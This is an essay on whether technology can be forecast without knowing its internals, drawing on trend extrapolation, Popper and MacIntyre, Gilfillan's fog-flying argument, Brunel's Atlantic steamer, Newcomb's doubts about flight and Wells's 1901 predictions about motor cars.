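# Can the direction of a technology be forecast without knowing how it works inside?

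## What is being forecast, and what counts as knowing the internals

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and processes will do, when they will appear and how widely people will use them. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the modern practice from 1945, when a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Other forecasters extrapolated from past measurements, such as speed or price, instead of asking experts.

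People disagree about whether the second procedure can work. Its defenders say a long record of improvement already reflects the effects of all the engineering, so a forecaster can extrapolate from it without knowing how the technology works. Its critics say some mechanism produces the improvement, and a forecaster who doesn't understand that mechanism can't tell when the improvement will stop. The National Research Council partly agrees with the critics. It says extrapolation gets harder if the forces that drove a trend change, so the forecaster has to consider what those forces were. But those forces may be external, such as a market or a war, rather than physical properties of the technology, such as those of steel.

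Some of the disagreement arises because people conflate several kinds of knowledge about a technology. One is its performance record, which measures what it does or costs over time without explaining how it works. Another is its physical limits, which people can know before anyone can build the device. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, the philosopher Karl Popper recalls the Viennese cabinetmaker who trained him in the 1920s and who had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine. The cabinetmaker thought the doubters would talk differently once somebody had made one. But conservation of energy rules out all such machines, so we can know his models would fail without examining how they were built.

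Engineering internals are how engineers build a technology and why it works, including its parts, design rules and failure modes. Uses and costs are who wants it, for what, and at what price. Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, considers this human side the main difficulty. In one of his examples, the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, although both supporters and opponents of the railway had expected it to replace them. There were more and more goods to move, and they still had to get to the station. Forecasters might have corrected their mistake by studying how grain got from the farm to the station, but not by studying boilers.

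Forecasters' claims vary just as much. A forecaster may claim only that something is possible, or she may name its direction of development, meaning what the technology will come to do and what it will replace. She may also put a date on it, describe the design that will succeed, or predict the effects on society. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. An early aviation writer named Dinwiddie, whose forecast The Engines of Our Ingenuity retells, reasoned his way to a flying wing with no struts or wires and with folding landing gear, which was not yet in use. He got much of the design right, but he valued streamlining because it would save fuel and did not foresee how fast aeroplanes would fly.

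Four sorts of knowledge and five sorts of claim make twenty pairs, and whether one needs to know the internals is a separate question for each. Some of these questions are easy. Physical limits can establish that a thing is impossible, but they are almost no help in predicting dates. Nobody can specify a winning design without knowing the engineering internals. Most of the contested pairs involve using the performance record to forecast direction or dates. Researchers have also tested the value of expertise directly, using scored forecasts.

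### Continuing a line, with an invented lamp

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a line fitted to past performance. Suppose a new kind of lamp gives 1 lumen of light per watt of electricity in its first year, 5.4 after five years, and 14.4 after ten. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the last two measurements would predict 32.4 lumens per watt for year 20. But the lamp reaches only 19.0 in year 15 and 19.8 in year 20, and then stops improving.

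The lamp has followed an S-curve, as single designs usually do, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve instead of a line. The National Research Council describes two such techniques, named after Gompertz and after Fisher and Pry, for judging when a product is near maturity and ready to be replaced. But early measurements give a poor estimate of the ceiling, and small errors in the first ten years of data can change that estimate a lot. An engineer who knows the temperature at which the filament melts can estimate the ceiling better, so knowing the internals does help in forecasting the future of a single design.

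Suppose two more kinds of lamp follow, one levelling off near 100 lumens per watt around year 40 and the next near 500 around year 60. A line drawn over the tops of the successive S-curves is called an envelope curve, and here it rises fivefold every twenty years. In year 20, an engineer who understood the first lamp perfectly would have said that 20 lumens per watt was the limit, which was correct for that lamp but far too low for lighting as a whole. A forecaster who knew only the envelope curve would have predicted the progress of lighting more accurately.

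But the envelope gives 2,500 lumens per watt for year 80, which is impossible because one watt of light amounts to at most 683 lumens, whatever emits it (that number, unlike the others, is real). The forecaster needs to know this physical limit to see the error, but doesn't need to know how any lamp is designed. The forecast also has a weakness that physics does not reveal. The envelope runs through the designs that won, so extending it assumes that someone will supply another winner on schedule, and three points on a chart are weak evidence for that.

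A related contrast is between the outside view and the inside view. The outside view is a forecast based on a class of similar past cases. If laboratories have announced ten successor lamps over the years and four reached the shops within fifteen years, the outside view gives the newest one a 40% chance of doing the same. The inside view is a forecast based on the newest lamp itself, its chemistry, its factory and its backers. The two are hard to keep apart because somebody has to decide which past cases are similar. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Green and Armstrong in which experts list analogous cases and rate their similarity to the target. An administrator then applies a rule chosen beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. Applying the rule is mechanical, but an expert who rates two technologies as similar is probably using some idea of how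 they work.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

All of this assumes that people can forecast the future of technology on rational grounds. Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that they cannot do so for a large part of it. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that let us predict its next stage. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* by naimisha_forest quotes his preface, where he says that he had earlier shown only that historicism was a poor method and had since refuted it.

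Popper's refutation starts from the premise that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the future course of history, insofar as it depends on that growth. Popper still allowed social predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, such as those economists make.

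In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, a man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, spokes and axle, then stops, because he has just invented the wheel and nobody is going to invent it now. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and when the invention consists of a new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

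MacIntyre gives two reasons why the many people who foresaw flight are not counterexamples to his argument. A flying machine was never radically new, since anyone with the concepts of a bird and a machine could combine them. And Jules Verne's foresight was mere foretelling, whereas the argument concerns predictions based on reasons. MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. Alonzo Church showed that for any calculus rich enough to express arithmetic, no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas are provable. MacIntyre infers that no program could identify which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. He says Alan Turing's theorem of the 1930s was therefore unpredictable, and so was the work on computers that depended on it.

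The argument from Church seems the weaker of the two, because Church ruled out a procedure that settles every formula, while MacIntyre's imaginary program has to identify only some. Even without any procedure, a mathematician can have good reason to bet that a particular conjecture will be settled.

The wheel is a more troublesome example, but it is unusually favourable to the argument because describing a wheel very nearly amounts to inventing it. Most technologies need long and expensive development between the concept and a working device, and people can make forecasts about that development. The argument also applies to engineers as much as to outsiders. If the next technology depends on a concept that nobody has yet, the engineer lacks it too, and her knowledge of present machines will not supply it. If the concept already exists, she has a real advantage because she knows which concepts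 are available. The argument therefore shows only that a forecast that specifies a mechanism requires knowledge of that mechanism, which sometimes nobody has.

An essay in The Philosopher widens the difficulty by pointing out that fields of knowledge interact, so a forecaster would have to predict the interactions of all of them to predict any one. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* narrows it by giving more weight than Popper did to motive, because people try to get what they want, and their wants steer research and hence what they will later know. This suggests looking for regularity in people's wants, though it does not make the content of a discovery predictable.

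Predictions of social effects face different obstacles, which engineering knowledge cannot remove. MacIntyre also traces unpredictability to decisions that people have not yet made and to rivals who try to mislead one another. He had defended a similar thesis in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), which Morrison (1972) rejected outright in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*. Charles Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the thesis but attributed the difficulty to the way people's interpretations of themselves help to make events what they are.

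### Gilfillan and flying in fog

The classic reply to the wheel argument is twenty years older than Popper's book. In 1937 a committee advising President Roosevelt published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word report directed by the Chicago sociologist William Ogburn, according to TIME's *Whither Technology?*. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) records that the report listed thirteen inventions to watch, including plastics, air conditioning and a mechanical cotton picker that might displace millions of field workers. S. Colum Gilfillan, a sociologist who studied invention, wrote the chapter on predicting inventions and used flying in fog as an example.

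Fog was then a mortal danger to aircraft. Rowe (1929) explained in *Flying and Landing in Fog* that an aeroplane stays up only by moving forward, so its pilot cannot stop and feel for the ground. Inventors were trying many solutions at once. Gilfillan called these equivalent inventions, because any of them would serve the same purpose. A forecaster could therefore expect the problem to be solved without knowing which invention would solve it.

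Accounts from the period show this variety. TIME's *Aeronautics Fog Eye* mentions highly sensitive altimeters, audible radio signals for the pilot, and a plan by the radio inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. that combined three radio compass stations, a television transmitter and an exact model of the airport to let the pilot "see" the hidden field. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* describes attempts to clear the fog off the runway. In the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Safe Flying* (1938), an inventor promised a screen that would show the view ahead through 50 miles of fog, though his picture still arrived some seconds late. Rowe observed that with a satisfactory helicopter, fog would cause only inconvenience and delay.

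The reasoning is probabilistic. Suppose ten teams each try a different approach, and each has a 20% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the forecaster can be 89% confident that at least one will succeed, even though no single team has better than a 20% chance. But if all ten need the same missing component, they fail together, and the chance that any succeeds drops back towards 20%. The forecaster therefore has to know roughly what each approach depends on, which takes some engineering knowledge, but far less than building any of them would. In the case of fog, the approaches were plainly diverse. Burning fog off a runway has little in common with a radio altimeter, and the helicopter shares almost nothing with either.

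This also avoids Popper's objection. *Humans and Future Communication Systems* argues that "pattern predictions", a term from the economist Friedrich Hayek, escape Popper's logical argument because they never state the exact solution to a technical problem. Gilfillan's forecaster predicts that people will find some way of moving heavy loads with less effort, which he can do without describing the wheel or inventing anything.

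The forecast about fog came true in substance. In June 1939, Science News ran the headline *All Landings Blind When Necessary, Experts Forecast*. In *R-A-D-A-R*, a radio talk given after the Battle of Britain, the engineer Charles Kettering reported that radar had proved very valuable for navigation in fog. Hammond's scheme did not include radar. The argument also did not yield a date, and airliners began landing automatically with passengers aboard only in the mid-1960s. Gilfillan knew that dates were a problem, and in *Invention and the Patent System* (1964) he complained that fundamental inventions take so long to mature that a seventeen-year patent expires well before it can reward the early inventors.

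When several devices can serve the same function, it is safer to forecast the function than any one device, which may lose to its rivals. Gilfillan's 1964 list of fundamental inventions included a newspaper printed in the home by radio. Ogburn had already seen the difficulty in 1947, in a passage reproduced in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*. He noted that the transmission worked, but readers could already get a cheap newspaper by mail or messenger. Farmers, whose papers came late, might want the machine if they had electricity and did not prefer to spend the money on something else.

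## Atlantic steamships, aeroplanes and the argument from size

Gilfillan reasoned from the number of separate attempts on a problem. Other forecasters have reasoned from physics, and one rule they used, the square-cube rule, has led to both right and wrong forecasts. It states that if an object doubles in length, breadth and depth, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. In the 1830s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel used it to argue, correctly, that a steamship could carry enough coal to cross the Atlantic. Around 1900 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrongly concluded from the same rule that no aeroplane built from known materials would carry a man any distance.

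### Coal for the Atlantic

Brunel's opponent was Dionysius Lardner, a lecturer and popular science writer who knew a great deal about steam engines. His chapter *Steam Navigation*, written late in 1835 for *The Steam Engine Familiarly Explained and Illustrated*, explained how sea salt crusted a ship's boilers, how paddles wasted power by pushing water downwards, and how a new condenser might save up to a third of the fuel. To estimate how far a steamer could go, he used performance records. The Admiralty's steamers had averaged 7¼ miles an hour over 51 voyages between Falmouth and Corfu, or 174 miles a day. He cut this to 160 for long voyages because storms and broken paddles delayed ships. For the longest voyages he allowed one horsepower to every four tons of ship. Boilers on land burned 15 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, and marine boilers about two-thirds as much.

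These figures imply a limit on range. At 10 pounds an hour, a ton of coal per horsepower lasts a little over nine days and takes the ship about 1,490 miles. The Admiralty's ships had room for coal equal to roughly a quarter to a third of their tonnage. A ship with four tons for every horsepower that gives a third of them to coal can go about 2,000 miles. This calculation doesn't depend on the ship's size. If engine power has to grow in step with tonnage, a ship twice as big carries twice as much coal but burns it twice as fast, so it goes no further.

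Lardner made his case publicly on 25 August 1836, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Bristol, where a company had just begun to build an Atlantic steamer. According to The Times, he took a ship of 1,600 tons and 400 horsepower, allowed it 2⅓ tons of coal per horsepower, and concluded that a steamer could run at most 2,080 miles. The newspaper gave the coal as 1,348 tons and the total load, including another 400 tons, as 1,748, which was more than the ship's tonnage. But 400 times 2⅓ is only 933, so the total should have been 1,333 tons, which fits but leaves little room for anything else. Either Lardner or the reporter made a mistake, and on the corrected figures the voyage looks difficult but possible.

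Lardner later complained, with some justification, that people had misreported him. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* reprints a story that circulated in America in 1853, in which a scientific man publishes a book proving that steam could never drive a vessel across the Atlantic, and a steamer arrives just as the book leaves the press. Lardner's claim was narrower. An account of his views in the Edinburgh Review of April 1837 called a permanent and profitable service in one trip highly improbable with the steam engines of the time, but expressly did not deny that a steamer might sometimes get across. *Steam Navigation* even predicted that imminent improvements would probably let steam connect the most distant points of the earth.

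But Lardner went too far in his own defence when he denied, in a letter to The Times in 1853, ever having held such an opinion. A correspondent replied with the sixth edition of Lardner's book. The Spectator reported that December that Lardner had written there that a steamer could carry enough coal for 2,500 miles but not for 3,500, and that he saw "little hopes" for a direct run from London to New York. He was right about the direction of development but wrong about the date. The Spectator thought he had made a very English mistake by judging the Atlantic crossing from what steamers had done so far.

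Brunel was then building the Great Western Railway from London to Bristol. In October 1835 he had suggested extending the line with a steamboat to New York, and most people in the room took it for a joke. In a report dated January 1836 he argued that it would work because a ship's tonnage grows as the cube of its dimensions, while the water's resistance grows only about as the square.

The coal a ship burns on a given voyage at a given speed depends on that resistance. Suppose a ship can carry 1,000 tons and burns 500 tons of coal on the crossing, half its capacity. A ship twice as long, broad and deep can carry 8,000 tons. At the same speed it meets about four times the resistance, so it burns about 2,000 tons of coal, a quarter of its capacity. If the dimensions double again, coal takes up an eighth. By this reasoning a big enough ship could cross any ocean, if somebody could build the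 hull and the engines.

Brunel's ship, the Great Western, left Bristol on 8 April 1838 and reached New York on 23 April with a quarter of her coal, nearly 200 tons, left. The Sirius had arrived a few hours earlier, after nineteen days at sea from Cork. Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space* describes the Sirius as a 700-ton former coastal packet that a rival company had chartered. She was about as big as the largest of Lardner's Admiralty steamers, so even a ship of that size could just manage the crossing. According to a well-known anecdote, her crew had to burn everything combustible on board, including a child's doll.

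Size explains only part of the Great Western's margin. She measured 1,340 tons to the 730 of the Admiralty's Messenger. If the two had the same shape, the Great Western would be about 22% longer, and the rule would cut the share of her capacity needed for coal by a little under a fifth. But Brunel's company also loaded some 800 tons of coal, about 60% of her measured tonnage and a far larger share than the Admiralty's ships had room for. The Great Western was also faster, at about 200 miles a day or better against Lardner's 160. Brunel had the right rule, but he also had a ship designed entirely for this one voyage.

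Lardner knew about engines but still got the forecast wrong, because he had the wrong relation between size and power. The Admiralty's records could hardly correct it, since they covered only ships of about 350 to 700 tons. Brunel needed only some geometry and one fact about water to make his forecast, but he needed a great deal more to build the ship. In June 1836 he warned the directors that very large marine engines could not simply be enlarged copies of small ones, since the iron got no stronger as the parts got bigger. He advised them to pay for Maudslay, Sons and Field, the most experienced makers, because on so long a voyage an engine that fell short of full power or burned too much coal might mean total failure.

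Brunel later applied the rule on the largest scale then possible in the Great Eastern, launched in 1858. She had room for 18,000 tons of coal and cargo and for 4,000 passengers, and Brunel meant her to steam to the East without refuelling. She could carry enough coal, as the rule predicted, but her owners put her on the Atlantic instead, where they could not fill her, and she proved more useful for laying telegraph cables than for carrying passengers. On the way to India, companies ran smaller ships between coaling stations. This was closer to what Lardner had described in *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, a later version of his book, with coal depots down the Red Sea and a 47-day journey from London to Bombay. Brunel's rule showed that a ship could carry all its coal, but not that this was cheaper than refuelling on the way.

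### Newcomb's buttons

In September 1901 Newcomb, one of the best-known scientists in America, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that the smallest flying machine would be the first to fly. If one machine is twice the size of another of the same design in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface to hold it up. He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful machine, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would have to wait for "some new metal or some new force".

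Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) reprints a later version, in which the watchmaker's machine carries a button. He gave no weights, but suppose the machine weighs 1 gram and the button 2 grams, so the wings lift 3 grams in total. If the inventor doubles every dimension, the wings lift 12 grams and the machine weighs 8, which leaves enough lift for two buttons. If he doubles every dimension again, the wings lift 48 grams but the machine weighs 64, so it cannot take off.

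Newcomb knew that the rule works the other way for ships. Water holds up a floating hull in proportion to its volume, so support grows as fast as weight, and he gave this as the reason ocean steamers had grown so large. He put balloons in the same class. He thought an airship at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long might outrun the fastest Atlantic liner, but he doubted that it could compete with the steamship for passengers and freight. This half of his argument has largely held up. The German airship Hindenburg, 804 feet long, carried paying passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, but airships never became serious competition for the liners.

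The button example is misleading because it keeps the speed the same. Lift depends on the area of the wing and on the square of its speed through the air, so a machine of twice the length can carry eight times the weight if it flies 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two). Newcomb had what he needed to see this, since he explains in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that a plane will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. He had a separate objection to speed. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) traces to the Independent of 22 October 1903, he imagined the owner of an aeroplane darting along at several hundred feet a second and asked how the man could stop, since he would fall as soon as he slowed down.

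But Newcomb's speed of a few hundred feet a second was for a wing only ten feet square. Eight weeks after the article appeared, the Wright brothers flew a machine with about 510 square feet of wing. It flew at about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second, and landed on wooden runners.

Newcomb made a similar assumption about materials. In 1901 he had asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium is nearly light enough, but a plain sheet of it that size would sag. The Wrights didn't need such a sheet, because they stretched cotton cloth over a wooden frame and braced two wings, one above the other, with struts and wire. Most of a structure like that is air, so it can be stiff without being heavy.

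Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had already pointed out an escape of this kind. He said an inventor could change the design, in effect combining many small machines, instead of enlarging the same one. Newcomb called this "quite true" and replied that his law covered only machines on the same model. Yet he ended the essay by declaring that it had been demonstrated that no possible combination of known substances, known machinery and known forces could carry men long distances through the air. To support that conclusion, he would have had to show that every other model failed as well, which he did not try to do.

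Newcomb also had an argument that did not depend on wings. He wrote that people have almost never solved a problem that defeated their predecessors, except by discovering some agency that their predecessors had not conceived of. This is a reasonable outside view, but it depends on which problems flight is compared with. Newcomb compared it with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had spent the early 1890s gliding down hills on wings he had made himself. Anyone who counted those glides as partial success would have put flight in a different class.

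The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) described Newcomb as still doubtful about the future of flying five years after the Wrights first flew. H. G. Wells had also doubted, in 1901, that aircraft would matter much for transport. After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's own demonstration against Newcomb.

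### Would the engines have given it away?

The square-cube rule makes large aeroplanes harder to build, mainly because they need more engine power for their weight. If an aeroplane doubles in every dimension and its wings stay equally efficient, its weight and drag both rise eightfold, and it has to fly 1.41 times as fast. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the engine must deliver 11.3 times as much power, or 41% more for every pound of aeroplane. A lighter engine of the same power therefore raises the limit on size. This suggests that someone in 1900 could have forecast flight without considering the wings, by plotting engine weight per horsepower and waiting for it to fall low enough.

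Engine weight per horsepower would have been a poor guide to which aeroplane would fly. Hiram Maxim, known for his machine gun, built a steam-driven flying machine that lifted itself off its rails in 1894. Its two engines gave about 360 horsepower between them and weighed a little under 2 pounds per horsepower, or perhaps 5 to 10 pounds with the boiler, burners and water. The petrol engine that Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, used in 1903 weighed around 4 pounds per horsepower with its water and fittings, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac twice. The Wrights' machine flew with the heaviest engine of the three for its power, which weighed about 180 pounds and gave about 12 horsepower, or 15 pounds per horsepower.

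The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, draws on an essay in which Maxim said that he had everything about flight working except the engine, because he could not get enough power from steam for its weight. The internal combustion engine later provided more power for its weight. The explanation is partly right, because a steam engine boils away its water, and an aeroplane that stayed up for long would have needed either a large supply or a heavy condenser. But a short hop needs neither, and Maxim had more than enough power for one. Maxim had apparently never followed up his experiment, and Newcomb took that as a sign that the difficulty of landing was insurmountable.

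A chart of engine weights doesn't show how much power flight takes. The Wrights' machine weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot. If its wings gave seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag, the propellers had to push with 107 pounds of force, which takes about 8.6 horsepower at 44 feet a second. If the propellers wasted a quarter of the engine's power, the engine had to supply about 11.5 horsepower, and the Wrights had 12. With less efficient wings or propellers, the same engine would have been too weak. Maxim's machine, which weighed about 8,000 pounds, needed far more power for every pound it lifted.

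The chart also leaves out control. By 1902 the Wrights had taught themselves to balance and steer a glider in the air, which Maxim had hardly attempted. A forecaster who considered the gliding results of 1902 together with the weights of petrol engines would have had good reason to expect powered flight within a few years, even without knowing how a carburettor worked. But she would have had to know that control was the missing part, and few people knew that in 1902, evidently not even Langley, who had a better engine than the Wrights.

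### The Flier and the Rocket Belt

Evans writes about new devices that look like toys. People laughed at aircraft, telephones and personal computers, but they also rightly laughed at many other things. So Evans thinks we can't predict anything from the objection "it's only a toy", or from the stock reply that people always say that. We need a theory of why a device will or won't get better.

Evans compares the Wright Flier with the Bell Rocket Belt, a pack from the early 1960s that lifted its wearer on jets of gas. The Flier could fly only about 200 metres, and the Rocket Belt could stay up for only 21 seconds. But nothing prevented people from building a better aeroplane, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel within six years. The Rocket Belt used almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes, which nobody can carry. He insists that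 this judgement doesn't rely on hindsight, because people could do the calculation in 1962.

The real figures are much worse than his, because a flyer must also lift the fuel he hasn't burned yet. Suppose 21 seconds of flight uses up a fifth of the take-off weight, which is about right for Bell's machine. The take-off weight must then be 1.25 times the final weight, and each further 21 seconds multiplies it by 1.25 again. Five minutes takes 24 times the final weight, and half an hour about 200 million times. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust about four times as fast, but half an hour would still take about 120 times the final weight, or over ten tonnes for a man and a light pack.

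A little physics therefore separates the two toys without any knowledge of valves or nozzles. But Newcomb also used a little physics, and in 1903 he would have wrongly grouped the Flier with the Rocket Belt. His calculation was narrower than the one for the Rocket Belt. It applied only to a machine that kept the same shape and speed as it grew, and an inventor could change either. The Rocket Belt calculation applies to any design that holds a man up by expelling material it carries.

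But a flying pack need not be a rocket. A jet engine expels air that it takes in from outside, so it has to carry much less. In 1969 Bell flew a belt with a small jet engine, and it could stay up for minutes, where the Rocket Belt had managed seconds. A forecaster in 1962 could rightly have written off the Rocket Belt, but if she had written off all personal flying packs on the same evidence, she would have made Newcomb's mistake. To rule them all out safely, she would have needed another argument, such as Evans's question of who would use the device if it became cheap and good. The jet belt was heavy, loud and complicated, and the army never adopted it.

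## The motor car as foreseen in 1901

In 1901 H. G. Wells, a novelist with a degree in zoology and not an engineer, asked what people would do with motor cars once the cars were good enough. *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life* (Wells, 1901) is a series of essays in which he tried to forecast the new century. He avoided fiction because a story has to settle on one future. He began with transport because he thought politics hardly affected it. He wrote that if Germany overthrew the British Empire, the door handles and ventilators might change, but the main development would continue, since it followed from ideas, experiments and economic laws that were "almost as inevitable as natural laws".

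### A pumping engine on wheels

Wells first asked why the steam locomotive had arrived when it did. People had known about steam for two thousand years, but he thought they had lacked a simple, profitable job on which to learn to use it. English coal mines supplied one because they flooded and needed pumping out. Savery, Newcomen, Watt and others improved pumping engines for a century, in steps so nearly obvious that several people often took the same one at once. Then Trevithick put an engine on wheels. Nobody had needed a pumping engine to be light, so the locomotive was too heavy for the road and had to run on the tramways that already carried heavy goods. Those tracks were as wide as a cart that one horse could pull. Railways kept that width, 4 feet 8½ inches, which Wells believed still limited trains to about fifty miles an hour.

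Wells got some of the engineering wrong. A reader named Rudolf Cyrian told him that several American trains averaged more than sixty miles an hour on the same gauge, and that English carriages were cramped because English lines allowed them less height and width. Wells printed the correction in a footnote. It did little to weaken his forecast, which started from what travellers wanted. They wanted a vehicle that would take them from door to door along ordinary streets and could also join special roads for fast, long journeys. The railway was a poor compromise by comparison, and he expected something to compete with it.

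The main obstacle was the engine, which in 1901 was clumsy, jerky and foul-smelling. Wells asked his readers to assume a light, powerful, quiet engine and wrote that "the problem will very speedily be solved". He expected this mainly because a great many people were working on it, and Gilfillan later reasoned the same way about fog. Wells didn't know which kind of engine would succeed. In another footnote he called the petrol engine experimental and hoped for a portable substance that wind or water power could split, and that would later release the energy to drive a piston or as electric current.

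So Wells borrowed his main technical premise from the inventors. The premise was correct, though an engineer could have examined it far better. Smil (2006) estimates in *Energy at the Crossroads* that by 1910 the petrol engine had already made more than 80% of the improvement it would make between 1885 and 2006.

Wells drew three forecasts from this premise. Lorries would carry goods and parcels for large carrier companies. A hired or private "motor carriage" would cover 300 miles or more in a day, and its passengers could dine where they chose or stop to pick flowers. Motor buses would compete with the suburban railways. Horse carts would then get in the way of the buses, so the bus companies would fight for the right to build private roads. These would be very wide and surfaced with good asphalt or, more probably, some entirely new material. Traffic in opposite directions would keep strictly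 apart, and streams of traffic would cross by bridges where routes branched. Wells reached these forecasts by thinking about convenience, competition and congestion, and needed no knowledge of mechanics.

Wells had described a motorway, but he expected it too soon. He imagined an Englishman in 1910 reading in a magazine, with surprise, about thousands of miles of such roads in America, Germany and elsewhere. By then America had a short private parkway on Long Island. Germany built most of its first motorways in the 1930s, and Britain, which he rightly expected to lag, opened its first in 1958. He expected bus companies to build the roads, but governments built nearly all of them. He also thought almost all the railway lines would still be in use after a hundred years, but Britain has closed about half of its lines.

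### Ships, submarines and airsickness

Some of his other forecasts were wrong. For London's Inner Circle railway he suggested seven moving platforms side by side, each four miles an hour faster than the last, so that the fastest would travel at 28. He implied that Londoners might have something similar within thirty or forty years. At sea, the steam turbine had just driven a destroyer at 41 miles an hour, and he had little doubt that ships would reach 50 and even 60 within a few years. The fastest destroyers only just passed 50 in the 1930s. He had extrapolated from speeds already reached, without allowing for how steeply the power a ship needs rises with its speed.

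Wells thought that somebody would very probably fly an aeroplane and land it safely before 1950. Yet he denied that flying would ever be "a serious modification of transport and communication", because he believed that people are land animals and that moving about in the air makes them sick and giddy. He expected the aeroplane to work but misjudged how passengers would tolerate it, so knowing more aerodynamics might not have improved his forecast.

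Wells took aircraft more seriously in war. He expected the side that won command of the air to see everything its enemy did, direct its guns from above and drop explosives far behind the lines. This was a good forecast of how military aircraft would be used, and in a 1914 novel he imagined them dropping atomic bombs. His forecast of their design was much worse. He proposed a row of gas bags that contracted like the swim bladder of a fish, with a steel prow for ramming balloons.

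The submarine is the clearest example of a mistake that an engineer could have prevented. Wells could not imagine one "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He pictured the crew breathing foul air at a pressure of four atmospheres, but a submarine's hull keeps out the pressure of the sea, so they breathe air at roughly surface pressure. The United States Navy had bought a working submarine the year before. The error also undermined his argument that a ship raiding enemy trade would not last long, because the telegraph would give away its position and it would run out of coal. That is a fair objection to a raider that can't hide, but submarines can, and German ones sank merchant ships by the thousand in the First World War. The Saturday Evening Post's *H.G. Wells' Predictions of War* quotes Wells writing during that war that the Germans had meant to launch their submarine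 attack from Calais.

### One man's marks

In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* for *The Futurist* magazine. About 80% were at least partly right and 60% were "extremely accurate", according to the summary in *The Wilson Quarterly*.

One man's grades are weak evidence, especially when he knows how the century turned out. Until someone else grades the same list independently, we can't tell how much of the score is due to Wells and how much to the grader. Graders would probably disagree most about the one-fifth of the predictions that fall between "partly right" and "extremely accurate". The score also needs a comparison, because some things about 1950 or 2000 were easy to foresee in 1901.

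The Wilson Quarterly credits Wells with foreseeing that most people would travel in independent road vehicles. Foresight Institute's *Where is my flying car?* reads the same chapter as predicting cars only for people who could afford a chauffeur, much as some people have private planes today. The second reading fits the text better. Wells compared the motor carriage with first-class rail travel, mentioned a driver, and left most other people to buses, bicycles and trains. He didn't give a price or say how many cars there would be. The Wilson Quarterly also gives him too much credit on language. It says he foresaw the dominance of English, "but perhaps French", although he warned readers against overrating English and thought it lacked the "contagious quality" of French.

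Foresight Institute quotes the historian D. S. L. Cardwell, who wrote that nobody foresaw the universal motor car. That may be true of published forecasters, but it is doubtful of the public. Flink (2010) says in *Car Culture* that Americans wanted a car for the masses long before Ford's Model T, and that from the beginning they expected more than the industry could make. They were waiting for a reliable car at a moderate price. An engineer who understood factories might have been more able to tell Wells that it was coming than one who understood only engines.

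### Horses and cars on one line

Wells also gave no rate at which cars would replace horses. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, offered a way to estimate such rates from market shares alone. They assumed that once a new technology has taken a few per cent of a market from an old one, it will go on to take the rest along an S-curve. If f is the new technology's share at time t, then

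f/(1 − f) = exp(a(t − t0))

where t0 is the date at which the two have equal shares and a sets the speed of the change. The left side is the ratio of new to old. It grows by the same percentage every year, so its logarithm makes a straight line on a chart, and two points are enough to draw one. When the new technology has 10% of the market the ratio is 1/9, and when it has 90% the ratio is 9, which is 81 times as much. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/a years.

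Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, applied the curve to American cars and non-farm horses and mules. Cars reached 1% of the total shortly after 1900 and 50% in 1917. If the first date was 1902, the ratio of cars to horses and mules grew 99-fold in fifteen years. The growth rate *a* is then about 0.31 per year, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about fourteen years, from 1910 to 1924. The same curve gives cars a share of about 98% in 1930. The actual share that year was nearly 99%, with 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses and mules.

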